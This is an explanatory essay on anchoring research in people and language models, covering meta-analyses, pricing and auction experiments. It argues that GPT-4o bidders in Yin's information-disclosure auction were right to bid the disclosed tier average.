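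Many Labs reported a larger effect size for anchoring than the original study had, but the two studies calculated it differently. An effect size is usually the difference between two groups divided by the spread of individual answers, so it can rise even as the difference shrinks if people's answers become more similar. A large published effect size therefore does not measure how far people moved towards an anchor, and it cannot replace the anchoring index.

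The Open Anchoring Quest dataset covers 96 studies, with 88,914 estimates from 21,359 people. Röseler and colleagues found no difference in the strength of anchoring between published and unpublished studies, or between preregistered and other studies. This is reassuring, because an effect can look stronger than it is when researchers don't publish studies that failed to find it. Röseler and Schütz have used the dataset for a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies.

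The most extensive summary is *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten that covers 2,601 effects. The average effect is 0.825 standard deviations and stays large after a correction for publication bias. If the estimates follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means that a randomly chosen person who saw the high anchor gives a higher answer than one who saw the low anchor about 72% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

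The results behind that average vary widely, and about 94% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The effect was weaker, and sometimes absent, when the anchor was a random number, when it came from a different dimension (such as a weight before a question about length), or when it appeared nearby but nobody asked people to consider it. The metastudy confirmed part of this pattern by experiment, finding that anchors had less effect when they were less informative about the answer.

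Random numbers provide the clearest test of anchoring in the narrow sense, as a bias, because any movement towards them is an error. But they also produce the least dependable effect. The anchors that reliably move people a long way tend to be ones that a sensible person might take seriously. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel shows that a random number can influence estimates, but the average of 0.825 does not measure how irrational people are.

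Paying people for accuracy probably does little to reduce anchoring, though the evidence is mixed. Tversky and Kahneman found that it did not help, whereas Schley and Weingarten found smaller effects in studies that offered incentives. Those studies may also differ from the others in other ways. The metastudy avoided this problem by assigning incentives at random, and it found little or no benefit.

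Anchors affect legal decisions much as they affect answers to laboratory questions. A meta-analysis by Bystranowski and colleagues, as summarised by Palo Alto University, found an effect of 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one. The second figure is probably higher because those studies compare a high anchor with a low one, so they add the high anchor's upward effect to the low anchor's downward effect.

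Knowledge only partly protects people from anchoring. In the metastudy, people who felt that they knew more about a topic anchored less. The distance from San Francisco to New York, which Americans are likely to know roughly, has the lowest index in the table above. But *What have I just done?* found that anchors influenced people's judgements of their own recent behaviour as strongly as their judgements of other people's.

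When an anchor might be informative, probability theory recommends that people move further towards it the less confident they are in their own estimate. The fact that less knowledgeable people anchor more is therefore not proof of bias. A bidder that has no information about its valuation except its tier is an extreme case, and should move a lot towards the tier average. Finding that it relied heavily on that average does not tell us whether it was biased.

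Plausibility has a more complicated effect. Even absurd anchors, such as an age of 140 for Gandhi's death, influence estimates. Some earlier experiments found that moderate anchors worked better than extreme ones, while the metastudy found larger effects for more extreme anchors. Both patterns can hold if a remote anchor moves people further in absolute terms but over a smaller share of the distance. An anchor of 2,000 miles moved the typical estimate of the Mississippi's length by 700 miles, or 58% of the way to the anchor. If an anchor of 20,000 miles moved it by 2,000 miles, the shift would be larger but cover only about 10% of the distance. Yin's bidders never faced an absurd number, because a tier average always lies within the range of valuations in the tier.

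Nobody has found a reliable way to identify people who are especially prone to anchoring. Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*. A person who follows the anchor on one question is not reliably more likely to do so on the next. A single anchored answer is therefore poor evidence of how prone that person is to anchoring, so researchers have to compare groups.

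### When people give a number too little weight

Psychologists who study advice give people numbers too, and they usually find the opposite mistake. In a typical experiment, a participant makes an estimate, learns what somebody else estimated, and then gives a final answer. Researchers measure the weight on the reference, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the other number that the final answer covers:

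weight on the reference = (final answer − first estimate) ÷ (disclosed number − first estimate)

Suppose Elif guesses that a river is 500 km long, hears that a colleague guessed 900 km, and settles on 620 km. She has moved 120 km across a 400 km gap, so her weight on the colleague's guess is 120/400, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the guess, and a weight of 1 means that she copied it.

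Suppose Elif and her colleague are equally accurate and make independent errors. She should then take the average, 700 km, because their errors partly cancel. If she gives the colleague's estimate a weight of *w*, her average squared error is multiplied by (1 − *w*)² + *w*². This factor is 1 if she ignores the colleague, 0.58 at a weight of 0.3, and 0.5, its minimum, at a weight of 0.5. If the colleague's errors are typically half as large as hers, the best weight rises to 0.8.

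People typically fall short of this. Röseler and Incerti's team, citing Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), note that participants in such studies give other people's information less weight than it deserves, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. One common explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but cannot see the adviser's.

The anchoring index is closely related to the advice measure, because it equals the weight people give the anchor if they all give it the same weight. An index of 0.49 would then mean that people give about half the weight to the anchor and half to the estimate they would have made without it. The earlier rough calculation of how far the tier average moved one of Yin's bidders gave the same kind of weight.

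An anchor can closely resemble advice. In their fourth time-pressure experiment, Röseler and Incerti's team took questions and anchors from Jacowitz and Kahneman and presented each anchor as another participant's example answer. The anchors had a large effect, and the team notes that the set-up resembled an advice experiment. The main difference was that participants made no estimate before seeing the number, so they had no first opinion to defend.

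A person could make both mistakes by treating every number the same way. Suppose Elif gives a weight of 0.3 to every number she hears. If the 900 km came from a roll of dice, she should have kept her own estimate, so her answer of 620 km is 120 km too high, and a psychologist would call the error anchoring. If it came from the equally accurate colleague, the best answer is 700 km, so hers is 80 km too low, and a psychologist would say that she discounted the advice. In Yin's auction, each bidder received the tier average before making an estimate, as people do with an anchor, but the seller had calculated it from true valuations, including the bidder's own, so it was more informative than most advice.

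## Human buyers and bidders: when a number moves what people will pay

Experiments in which people price goods are closer to Yin's auction than experiments in which they estimate the size of rivers and mountains. Researchers can check an estimate of a river's length, but nobody can look up what a keyboard is worth to a particular buyer, and the buyer may not know either.

### Digits that moved prices

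In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 MBA students six products, including a cordless keyboard, two wines and a box of chocolates. The products cost about $70 on average in shops, but the students did not see the prices. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it.

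The students could end up buying a product. If a student's stated maximum counted, the researchers drew a price at random, and the student bought the product at that price unless it exceeded the maximum. As in a second-price auction, the stated maximum determined whether the student bought but not the price they paid, so students did best by answering honestly.

Students whose digits were above the median offered 57% to 107% more than the others, depending on the product. The 20% of students with the lowest digits would pay $16 on average for the keyboard, and the 20% with the highest would pay $56. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. They seemed to know which product they preferred, but not how much either was worth to them.

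A buyer might be unsure about a keyboard because they have never used it, so Ariely and his co-authors had 132 people price something they had just experienced, an unpleasant 30-second tone played over headphones. Some participants first considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others considered 50 cents. They then named the lowest payment they would accept for tones of various lengths. Those given the 10-cent anchor asked for 40 cents on average, and those given the 50-cent anchor asked for 60 cents.

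The team repeated the experiment with social security digits as anchors and ten times the stakes, because people might take an offer of 50 cents as a hint that the tone could damage their hearing. The digits still affected their prices. These participants also ranked the tone against other nuisances, such as missing a bus. Their digits had no detectable effect on the ranking, so the anchor apparently changed the price they put on the tone but not how unpleasant they found it. This fits the theory that anchors distort how people use a scale.

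Another of the experiments tested whether people treat anchors as evidence. Participants heard three different tones, each after a question about a possible payment. Some were asked about 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the others were asked in reverse order. If people treated the payments as evidence of what such tones are worth, the order should not matter. But the first payment had the most influence. For the last tone, people who had started with 90 cents asked for 63 cents, while those who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents.

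### An auction with anchored bidders

The experiment closest to Yin's was an auction. Ariely and his co-authors divided 53 students into groups of six to eight, and the students in each group bid for the chance to be paid to listen to the tone. The three lowest bidders listened, and each received the fourth-lowest bid. Winners' own bids did not set their payment, so the best strategy was again to bid the lowest payment they would accept.

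Before bidding, each group considered a payment of either 10 cents or $1. The average bids for tones of 10, 30 and 60 seconds were 24, 38 and 67 cents after the low anchor, and 47 cents, $1.32 and $2.11 after the high one. Averaged over the three lengths, bids were 87 cents higher after the high anchor. The anchors differed by 90 cents, so the anchoring index is 0.97, about twice the average for Jacowitz and Kahneman's estimation questions.

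Nine rounds of bidding did not bring the low-anchor and high-anchor groups together, although economists often expect markets to correct such errors. The experimenter wrote every bid on a board, and the spread of bids shrank in seven of the eight groups. But all the members of a group had considered the same anchor, so moving towards one another did not reduce its effect. Because members influenced one another's bids, the experiment effectively compared eight groups, and the index of 0.97 is less certain than a sample of 53 suggests.

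### Weaker and failed replications

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the product experiment with students in a laboratory at UCLA. A computer drew the anchors, because some students in a pilot had worried about revealing their social security digits. Among 78 students who stated what they would pay, those with anchors from 0 to 19 offered $31 for a keyboard and those with anchors from 80 to 99 offered $28. Other students stated the lowest price at which they would sell a product, and those with high anchors asked for slightly more. The team found no anchoring among 108 students who priced simple lotteries.

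In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the first tone experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The average price was 20 cents after the low anchor and 25 cents after the high one. The 29% difference was about half the original and could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.25). The replication followed Ariely's team in counting any price above 100 cents as 101 cents, and without that adjustment the difference disappeared.

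In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013), a post on the blog Data Colada, the psychologists Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson objected that the Bologna experiment was too imprecise to count as a failed replication. Nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to reduce them.

The two sides could disagree partly because the effect can be measured in cents or in percentages. Maniadis and his co-authors give a 95% confidence interval of −4 to 15 cents for the difference, which excludes the original difference of 20 cents. But 15 cents is more than three quarters of the low-anchor average in Bologna, whereas the original difference was 50%. In percentage terms, the true effect could be zero or larger than the original.

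A more precise experiment in Amsterdam had 316 people each roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, say whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it, and then name their lowest selling price. Each extra euro in the rolled price raised the lowest selling price by only 2 cents, with a confidence interval from −10 to 14 cents. Ariely's students had also priced wine, and their prices rose with their digits, so wine's familiarity may not explain the Amsterdam result.

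The table shows these results on the anchoring-index scale, calculated from the published averages. The figures for the product experiments are calculated as if the anchors were evenly spread, with the lowest and highest fifths about $80 apart. The Amsterdam figure is the change in selling price for each one-euro increase in the anchor.

| Experiment | Source of the anchor | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|
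| Six products, Ariely and colleagues | Social security digits | 0.14 to 0.49 |
| Six products, buyers, Fudenberg and colleagues | Computer draw | −0.07 to 0.02 |
| Tone, Ariely and colleagues | Experimenter's question | 0.49 |
| Tone, Maniadis and colleagues | Experimenter's question | 0.14 |
| Tone, auction, Ariely and colleagues | Experimenter's question | 0.97 |
| Wine, Amsterdam | Participant's own dice | 0.02 |

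The Amsterdam researchers also combined 19 studies in which people priced things with real money at stake. Anchors had a sizeable effect when people could have thought they were informative, and practically none when people could see that they were random. The researchers counted social security digits among the doubtful cases because some of Chapman and Johnson's participants had thought the digits were informative.

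People can follow a number without mistaking it for information, as Chapman and Johnson's participants did. Few studies have used visibly random anchors, and those studies differ from the rest in other ways. Still, they show that random numbers do not reliably move what people will pay. If Yin's bidders had adopted an irrelevant average, they would have been more suggestible than the people in Amsterdam.

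### Prices that carry information

Outside the laboratory, few prices are random. A list price, for instance, reflects what the seller knows and hopes. Northcraft and Neale (1987) gave estate agents different list prices for the same property, and the agents valued it more highly when the list price was higher. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* later found an anchoring index of 0.67 among estate agents, which is high for people with professional experience of valuing houses.

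Some of that movement may have been reasonable. The owner of a house may know about a new roof or a damp cellar that a visitor would miss, so an agent who did not know how the researchers chose the list price had some reason to move an estimate towards it. The index of 0.67 does not show how much of the movement was an error.

List prices may also matter less in real sales. Across more than 14,000 transactions, listing the average home 10% to 20% too high was associated with a sale price only $117 to $163 higher. Buyers spend their own money and can compare houses and walk away, whereas the agents only had to name a figure.

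Art auctions make it easier to separate bias from inference because some paintings come up for sale more than once. A painting's earlier price reflects both its quality and the market at the time. Suppose two equally good paintings last sold for $120,000 in a boom and $80,000 in a slump. A buyer who allows for the change in the market should value them equally today. If the first now sells for more, buyers have been influenced by the part of its old price that came from the boom.

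Economists found this pattern in sales of Impressionist and contemporary paintings. Their method assumes that a painting's quality stays the same between sales, which is realistic unless, for example, it is exposed as a fake. This evidence comes closer than any other from real markets to showing anchoring in the narrow sense.

Starting prices can have the opposite effect. Ku, Galinsky and Murnighan (2006) found that auctions with lower starting prices could end in higher sale prices. A low starting price lets more people join in, and those who have bid may become reluctant to give up. Newcomers may also infer from the number of bidders that the item is valuable. But in home sales where an independent appraiser had valued each property, an asking price 5% below the appraisal tended to lower the sale price by about 4%. The outcome probably depends on whether the low price attracts enough extra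 bidders to make up for the lower starting point.

### Bidders who know their own valuations

Ivanova-Stenzel and Seres (2019), in *Are Strategies Anchored?*, explain why earlier auction studies, including the one by Ku and colleagues, cannot separate bias from inference. Bidders usually saw other numbers besides the one under study, and in nearly all of the studies they brought their own valuations, which the researchers could not observe. If people bid more after seeing a high starting price, they may have learned something about the item, misjudged its worth, or raised their bids without changing their minds about its worth. The only study they list that assigned valuations to bidders used an informative anchor, a temporarily available price for buying the item outright.

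Ivanova-Stenzel and Seres therefore told 232 students in Berlin exactly what each item was worth to them. The students bid in pairs over 20 rounds and saw no results until the end. In each round, a student's valuation was a whole number from 30 to 90, with each number equally likely.

Most of the students took part in first-price auctions, in which the best bid depends on how the rival bids. Suppose the rival always bids halfway between 30 and their own valuation, so that their bids are spread evenly from 30 to 60. A bid of *b* in that range wins with probability (*b* − 30)/30. A bidder with valuation *v* gains *v* − *b* by winning, so the average gain is (*v* − *b*)(*b* − 30)/30. This is largest at *b* = (*v* + 30)/2, halfway between 30 and the bidder's valuation, so a student with a valuation of 70 should bid 50.

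Some students also drew a chip with a number between 91 and 120, which only determined their partner. In auctions without a bid limit, these students bid 3.4 points more on average than students without a chip. Among students without chips, a bid limit of 115 led to bids about 4 points higher than a limit of 95, although nobody had a reason to bid above 90 under either limit.

In a Dutch auction, the price falls until a bidder stops it. Starting the price at 115 instead of 95 lowered bids by about 3.4 points. The price fell one point every half second, so the higher start gave bidders ten more seconds, and Ivanova-Stenzel and Seres suggest that they used the time to think.

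The chips are weaker evidence of anchoring than they first appear, because bids seem to have responded to having a number, regardless of which number it was. Anchoring should have made low chips reduce bids, but chips numbered from 1 to 29 raised them by 4.5 points compared with having no chip. High chips led to bids only 0.1 points above those with low chips, although the numbers were about 90 points apart, which gives an anchoring index of roughly 0.001.

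The published significance levels may also understate the role of chance. Each condition ran in a single session of 22 or 24 students, so anything unusual about one session would look like an effect of the condition. The analysis treats a student's 20 bids as independent, although someone who bids high in one round will probably bid high in the next.

### Anchored beliefs about rivals

A number could influence a bid even if the bidder knows exactly what the item is worth to them. Ivanova-Stenzel and Seres (2022), in *Anchored Strategic Reasoning*, define belief anchoring as the effect of an irrelevant number on a player's beliefs about what opponents will do. In an auction, a higher anchor makes the bidder think high rival bids are more likely, and the bidder then responds sensibly to that mistaken belief.

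Suppose the student with a valuation of 70 sees a large number and then expects the rival to bid 6 points more than before, between 36 and 66. The student's best bid is now (70 + 36)/2, or 53. This is a rise of 3 points, about as much as the bids of the students with chips rose, even though the student's valuation has not changed.

Anchored beliefs can move a decision away from the number. Suppose two firms are choosing how much to produce, and an anchor leads one of them to expect a large output from the other. Its best response is to produce less, whereas a direct pull on its decision would raise its output. An experiment could use this difference to tell the two effects apart, but Ivanova-Stenzel and Seres have not run one. Their second paper is theoretical and takes its data from the first, in which nobody asked the students what they expected their rivals to bid.

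In a second-price auction, belief anchoring should have no effect, because the best bid does not depend on what rivals do. A disclosed number can still change what a bidder thinks the item is worth, or change the bid directly. Yin's bidders fit the first case when they took the tier average as their estimate, and one fit the second when it estimated about 0.7 and bid 0.661. The definition Ivanova-Stenzel and Seres propose covers neither case, because it concerns an irrelevant number and beliefs about rivals, while the tier average was relevant to the bidder's own valuation.

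### No human has faced the same message

Bidders in these experiments were never told the average valuation of a group that included them. The nearest equivalent is the board in the tone auction, which showed each student every bid in the group, including their own. But the board listed bids, not true valuations, and because the students had already heard the tone, they could not learn from other people's bids how much the tone bothered them. The tier average, by contrast, gave Yin's bidders information about their own valuations.

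The Amsterdam experiment had a second stage that also resembles Yin's set-up. After naming a selling price, people traded the wine in groups of two or eight and then named a price again. The typical distance between a person's price and their group's original average fell from €2.06 to €1.64. People may have wanted to conform, or they may have used the other traders' offers to estimate the wine's shop price. Either explanation could also account for Yin's data.

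Nobody therefore knows how often people in the position of Yin's bidders would adopt the tier average. Research on advice suggests that they might give it less weight than it deserves, especially if they had already formed an estimate. In that case, GPT-4o's tendency to bid the average would differ from human behaviour.

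## Is adopting the average a mistake? The argument from expected value

Research on advice compares the weight people give a number with the weight it deserves. In Yin's auction, the tier average deserved full weight from any bidder that had nothing better to go on. If so, a bidder that adopted the average and bid it made no mistake. The argument has four premises:

1. The bidder knows its tier and the tier average, and nothing else that bears on its own valuation in particular.
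2. The average includes the bidder's own valuation, and nothing the bidder knows distinguishes it from the other members of the tier.
3. All the members therefore have the same expected valuation. These expected valuations must add up to the tier's total, so each one equals the average.
4. A risk-neutral bidder in a second-price auction should bid its expected valuation.

If the premises are true, the average is the correct bid, and nobody needs a bias to explain it.

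### Why the average is the right estimate

Suppose a tier has *k* members and an average of *A*, so the members' valuations add up to *kA*. The bidder cannot tell itself apart from the others, so it should expect the same valuation, *m*, for every member. These expected valuations must also add up to *kA*, so *km* = *kA* and *m* = *A*.

The tier with valuations of 0.62, 0.71, 0.88 and 0.95 has an average of 0.79. A member that learns the average does not know the four figures, but it is equally likely to hold any of them. Its expected valuation is therefore a quarter of their sum, which is also 0.79. Any other four figures with the same average would give the same answer.

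The proof does not use the cut-off, the size of the tier or the uniform distribution, so it applies to Yin's bidders, who knew only the distribution. A bidder should adopt the average even if it also knows the cut-off. A bidder that knows its tier starts at 0.4 expects a valuation of 0.7. If it then learns that the tier average is 0.661, it should lower its estimate to 0.661, because its own valuation is included in that average.

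A bidder's best estimate of its own valuation depends on whether the disclosed average includes it. Suppose a bidder knows that its tier starts at 0.8 and learns that the average is 0.85. It should expect its own valuation to be 0.85 if the average includes it, but 0.9 if the average covers only the other members, because the program drew its valuation separately from theirs. Yin describes the number as the average valuation within the tier, which includes everyone in it. The prompt's wording is vaguer, and a bidder could take "the average value of all bidders in the same tier with you" to mean only the others. A bidder that doesn't know the cut-off would still use the others' average as a guide to where the tier lies, so the two readings usually lead to similar estimates.

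Tversky and Kahneman treat this kind of inference as correct in their 1974 article, which is reprinted at the start of the book Yin cites for the anchoring effect. They explain that if descriptions of several companies contain nothing relevant to their profits, a forecaster should predict the same figure for all of them, such as the average profit.

The article also reports that people can do this. Participants heard that a group consisted of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. When they knew nothing about the person picked from the group, they used the group figure as their estimate and put the chance that he was an engineer at 70%, which Tversky and Kahneman consider correct. But participants ignored the group's makeup when they also read an uninformative description. After reading that "Dick" was 30 years old, married, able and well liked, they put the chance at 50%, whether the group contained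 70 engineers or 30.

This result is some evidence that people in the position of Yin's bidders would adopt the average, whereas research on advice suggests they would give it too little weight. The engineer experiment is closer to the bidders' situation in one respect, because its participants also had no earlier estimate to defend. But they judged a probability and did not have to pay for anything.

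### From the estimate to the bid

Bidding one's expected valuation is right only if rivals' bids contain no further information about that valuation. Sorokin meets this condition by assuming that valuations are independent and that each bidder's message depends only on its own valuation. A tier average violates the second assumption because it depends on every member's valuation. A member that knows the average can infer from another member's high valuation that the remaining valuations, including its own, are probably lower.

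The condition still holds in Yin's auction, because the other members of a bidder's tier do not know their valuations either. They all receive the same average and can base their bids only on that, so a member learns nothing new from the others' bids. Bidders outside the tier do know their valuations, but those do not help a member work out how its own valuation differs from the rest of its tier's.

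The assumption that bidders are risk-neutral is harder to check. The prompt described each agent as "a rational bidder" and did not mention risk. A risk-averse bidder could sensibly offer a little less than the average, but the average would still be the right estimate.

### A benchmark for each message

The same reasoning gives a correct-inference benchmark for the other messages. The table sets it beside the estimates that Yin reports.

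| Message | Correct estimate | GPT-4o's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact valuation | That valuation | That valuation |
| No information | 0.5 | 0.5 in the published example |
| High tier, no average | Depends on the assumed cut-off | About 0.75 |
| Tier and tier average | The average | Often the average, about 0.7 in one example |

For the tier-only message, 0.75 is correct if the high tier is the upper half of the range. A bidder that considers every cut-off from 0 to 1 equally likely should say 0.67 instead. A valuation *v* falls in the high tier if the cut-off is below *v*, which has probability *v*, and weighting each valuation by this probability gives an average of 2/3. The prompt gave no reason to prefer either assumption, so neither estimate is a clear error.

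No fixed guess can be right at all four of Yin's cut-offs. A guess of 0.75 is above the high tier's expected valuation by 0.15 and 0.05 at the lower two cut-offs and below it by 0.05 and 0.15 at the upper two. Using the disclosed average removes this error over many rounds.

The next table shows how far three estimates typically lie from a high-tier bidder's actual valuation. Each figure is the square root of the average squared error.

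| Cut-off | Fixed guess of 0.75 | Expected valuation, if the bidder knows the cut-off | Tier average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The tier average is the best of the three estimates at every cut-off. It is slightly better than an estimate based on the cut-off alone because it also reflects the valuations drawn in that round. But at a cut-off of 0.2 it is still off by 0.22, because valuations within such a wide tier vary a lot. A bidder that adopts the average there has reasoned correctly but still has only a rough idea of what the item is worth to it.

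### What correct bidders would pay the seller

Yin found that the seller earned the most by pooling only the highest valuations and disclosing their average. Bidders that follow the argument above produce this pattern without any bias.

Ten valuations drawn from the uniform distribution divide the range from 0 to 1 into eleven gaps of equal average size. The second-highest valuation has nine of those gaps below it, so the average price under full disclosure is 9/11, or 0.818.

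Now suppose the seller pools valuations of 0.8 or more. If at least two bidders are in the high tier, they all bid the tier average and the winner pays it. Over many rounds that price averages 0.9. The probability of having at least two members is 1 minus the probabilities of having none and exactly one:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ = 0.624

In the other 37.6% of auctions, the price is the second-highest valuation, as under full disclosure. It must be below 0.8 in these auctions. To find its average, multiply each possible price *t* by its probability density, 90*t*⁸(1 − *t*), and add up the results from 0 to 0.8. This gives 9 × 0.8¹⁰ − (90/11) × 0.8¹¹, or 0.264, and dividing by 0.376 gives an average price of 0.701. The expected revenue is therefore:

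0.624 × 0.9 + 0.376 × 0.701 = 0.825

With a cut-off of 0.6, at least two bidders are in the high tier in 95.4% of auctions, and the price in those auctions averages 0.8. In the remaining 4.6% the price averages 0.534, so the expected revenue is 0.788. Pooling lowers revenue at this cut-off and raises it slightly at the higher one.

The number of bidders in the tier explains the difference. Under full disclosure, the second-highest of two bidders is on average a third of the way up the tier. The tier average is halfway up, so pooling raises the price. With three bidders, the second-highest is also halfway up on average, so pooling makes no difference on average. With four or more, the second-highest is on average more than halfway up, so pooling lowers the price. At a cut-off of 0.8, exactly two bidders are in the tier in 30% of auctions, and four or more in 12%. At 0.6, these shares are 12%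 and 62%.

Bergemann and colleagues find the best cut-off by asking what happens when the seller lowers it slightly. If the second-highest bidder was just below the old cut-off, it joins the pool and bids the pool's average instead of its lower valuation, so the seller gains. If the second-highest bidder was already in the pool, the seller loses, because admitting lower valuations reduces the average that everyone in the pool bids. Both effects are proportional to the gap between the pool's average and the valuation at the cut-off. At the best cut-off the gain equals the loss, so the gap cancels out and the best share of valuations to pool depends only on the number of bidders.

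The best rule pools 2.25 bidders on average when there are three, and the figure falls towards 1.79 as the number of bidders grows. In an example equivalent to an auction with five bidders, *Information Design and Mechanism Design* (2026) finds a cut-off of about 0.6, which again leaves about two bidders in the pool. According to the paper, the rule sustains competition among the highest bidders but reduces efficiency.

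That cost is large compared with the seller's gain. For ten bidders with uniform valuations, pooling at 0.8 reduces the winner's average profit from 0.091 to 0.056. The seller gains only 0.007 of the 0.035 that the winner loses. Nobody gets the other 0.028, because the item goes to a random member of the tier rather than to the bidder who values it most.

### Cut-offs or ranks?

These calculations follow Yin's formula, which assigns each bidder to a tier by comparing its valuation with a fixed cut-off. But Yin's discussion of the results mentions pooling "the top two bidders", as if the program had ranked the ten bidders in each round. Always pooling the top two would give an average price of (10/11 + 9/11)/2, or 0.864. This is more than the 0.825 above, even though a cut-off of 0.8 is almost exactly the best policy in Bergemann and colleagues' model. The seller in that model must base each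 bidder's message on that bidder's valuation alone, so it cannot rank the bidders.

Ranking would also explain a result that does not fit the cut-offs. Yin reports that pooling the low tier consistently earned about as much as full disclosure. With a cut-off of 0.8, theory predicts that pooling lowers revenue from 0.82 to 0.70. If the program ranked the bidders, revenue should not fall, because at least the top two would always know their valuations and set the price.

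If Yin ranked the bidders, the experiment could detect the benefit of pooling more easily than the formula implies. The gain from pooling the top two would be 0.045, about three times the sampling error when comparing two sets of 100 rounds. The argument for bidding the average holds whether tiers were set by rank or by a cut-off, because in both cases the members of a tier cannot tell themselves apart.

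### A rule the bidders did not know

Sorokin assumes the seller commits to a message rule that all the bidders know, but Yin's bidders did not know the rule. A bidder that has the tier average no longer needs the cut-off, but it does need to know something about who receives the average.

Suppose the publisher sends the average of 0.79 only to the members below it, whose valuations are 0.62 and 0.71. The message is true, but a bidder that receives it has an expected valuation of 0.665 and will probably pay too much if it bids 0.79. The symmetry no longer holds because only the below-average members of the tier receive the message. A publisher that wants higher bids has a motive to disclose the average selectively.

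Yin sent the average to every member of the tier, so bidders that assumed equal treatment were right. But they had no guarantee of it, because the prompt stated only that the auctioneer "may give you more information". A suspicious bidder could reasonably have bid below the average, so adopting it was correct given some trust in the seller.

Bidders also had no way to learn more than the seller told them. Tian studies auctions in which they can pay to find out their valuations. If all four members of the example tier bid 0.79, the winner would pay 0.79 and gain nothing on average. A member that learned its own valuation before bidding would win only if the valuation was 0.88 or 0.95, for a gain of 0.09 or 0.16. Its average gain across the four equally likely valuations would be 0.0625, so it should investigate if doing so costs less than that. Tian proves that once bidders have this option,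 revealing low valuations and pooling high ones is no longer generally the seller's best rule. GPT-4o did not have the option, and bidding the average was the best it could do.

### An estimate "slightly above" the average

The bidder with a tier average of 0.661 wrote that its valuation was probably "slightly above this average, at around 0.7". It neither gave nor had a reason to place itself above the average. If the tier had six members and each expected 0.7, their expected valuations would add up to 4.2, but the tier's total was 3.97. The prompt's statement that the bidder's valuation was higher than some others' may have influenced the model, but that statement applied equally to everyone in the tier.

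Yin's explanation, that bidders start at the disclosed number and fail to move away from it, assumes that a better estimate was available. In the classic experiments, people who start at 10% when estimating the share of United Nations members that are African should move up, because they know something about Africa and the United Nations. But Yin's bidder knew nothing that favoured a higher estimate over a lower one.

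The estimate of about 0.7 gave the disclosed number too little weight compared with the benchmark, so the error is more like discounting advice than anchoring.

The bid of 0.661, which Yin's measure counts as underbidding, was exactly right for a risk-neutral bidder.

This bidder's mistaken estimate would not have shown up in its profits. If it had offered 0.7 while the others in its tier offered 0.661, it would have won and paid 0.661, the item's expected value. It would have lost money on average only if another bidder in the tier had also bid too high.

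### A right answer from mere copying

The correct bids, like the prices, do not show that GPT-4o worked out its expected valuation, because a program that copied the average would have made the same bids.

The published explanations do not settle the matter. One bidder received an average of 0.6657625810811798, wrote that its valuation was probably "around this average", and bid the number to all 16 decimal places. The repeated digits alone don't show mindless copying, because a bidder that knew its exact valuation was 0.3568638462861372 also repeated every digit, which was plainly right. Both published explanations for adopting an average go straight from the number to the estimate, without mentioning that the average includes the bidder's own valuation or that the bidder has no reason to think itself different from the others.

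The messages with no number to copy are better evidence of reasoning. A bidder with no information explained that it expected the midpoint of the distribution and bid 0.5, and the high-tier bidders estimated about 0.75. Neither figure appeared in the prompt, so GPT-4o could produce sensible expected valuations itself. This makes it more plausible that it recognised the tier average as an expected valuation, but it may still have copied a usable number when the prompt supplied one.

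More bids of the same kind would not help distinguish copying from inference, because nearly all bidders would adopt the average under either explanation. Someone who initially considers the two equally likely should still consider them equally likely after seeing a thousand bidders adopt the average.

### What the label can mean here

Yin defines anchoring as relying heavily on reference points, "such as disclosed average values", when making decisions. The models' bidding fits this loose definition. But Yin also calls anchoring a cognitive bias, and a bias requires an error. Yin reports that disclosing the average brought bids closer to what the paper defines as rational behaviour.

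This condition could not have revealed anchoring in the narrow sense of giving a number too much weight. An anchor ordinarily pulls an estimate no further than the anchor itself, and in this auction the disclosed average was the correct estimate. To test for anchoring in this sense, researchers have to supply a number that deserves less than full weight.

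## Irrelevant numbers: when language models move and when they do not

*Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge, 2023) found no anchoring when GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, estimated the length of strings of symbols after reading an unrelated number. Later experiments on other models and questions did find anchoring, ranging from almost no effect to complete adoption of the number.

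An irrelevant number deserves no weight, so it allows the test for anchoring in the narrow sense that Yin's tier average could not provide.

### Fjords, pelicans and a slot machine

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested eleven models on SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions. A language model drafted the questions, and human annotators picked those whose answers they could verify but the models seemed not to know.

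Sixty of the questions follow the two-step procedure that psychologists use with people. For example, the model classifies the number of fjords in Norway as higher or lower than 2,500, and then estimates the number. The other forty put a sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question such as how much a pelican weighs.

Only the slot machine is plainly irrelevant, because a model could reasonably take the figure of 2,500 fjords as a hint.

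Huang and colleagues generally asked each question 100 times per condition. They counted a two-step question as anchored if its anchoring index was above 0.4 and the answers after the high and low anchors differed significantly. They counted a slot-machine question as anchored if the sentence changed the answers significantly and by more than 20% on average. The table shows seven of the eleven models.

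| Model | Average index, two-step | Two-step questions anchored | Slot-machine questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |
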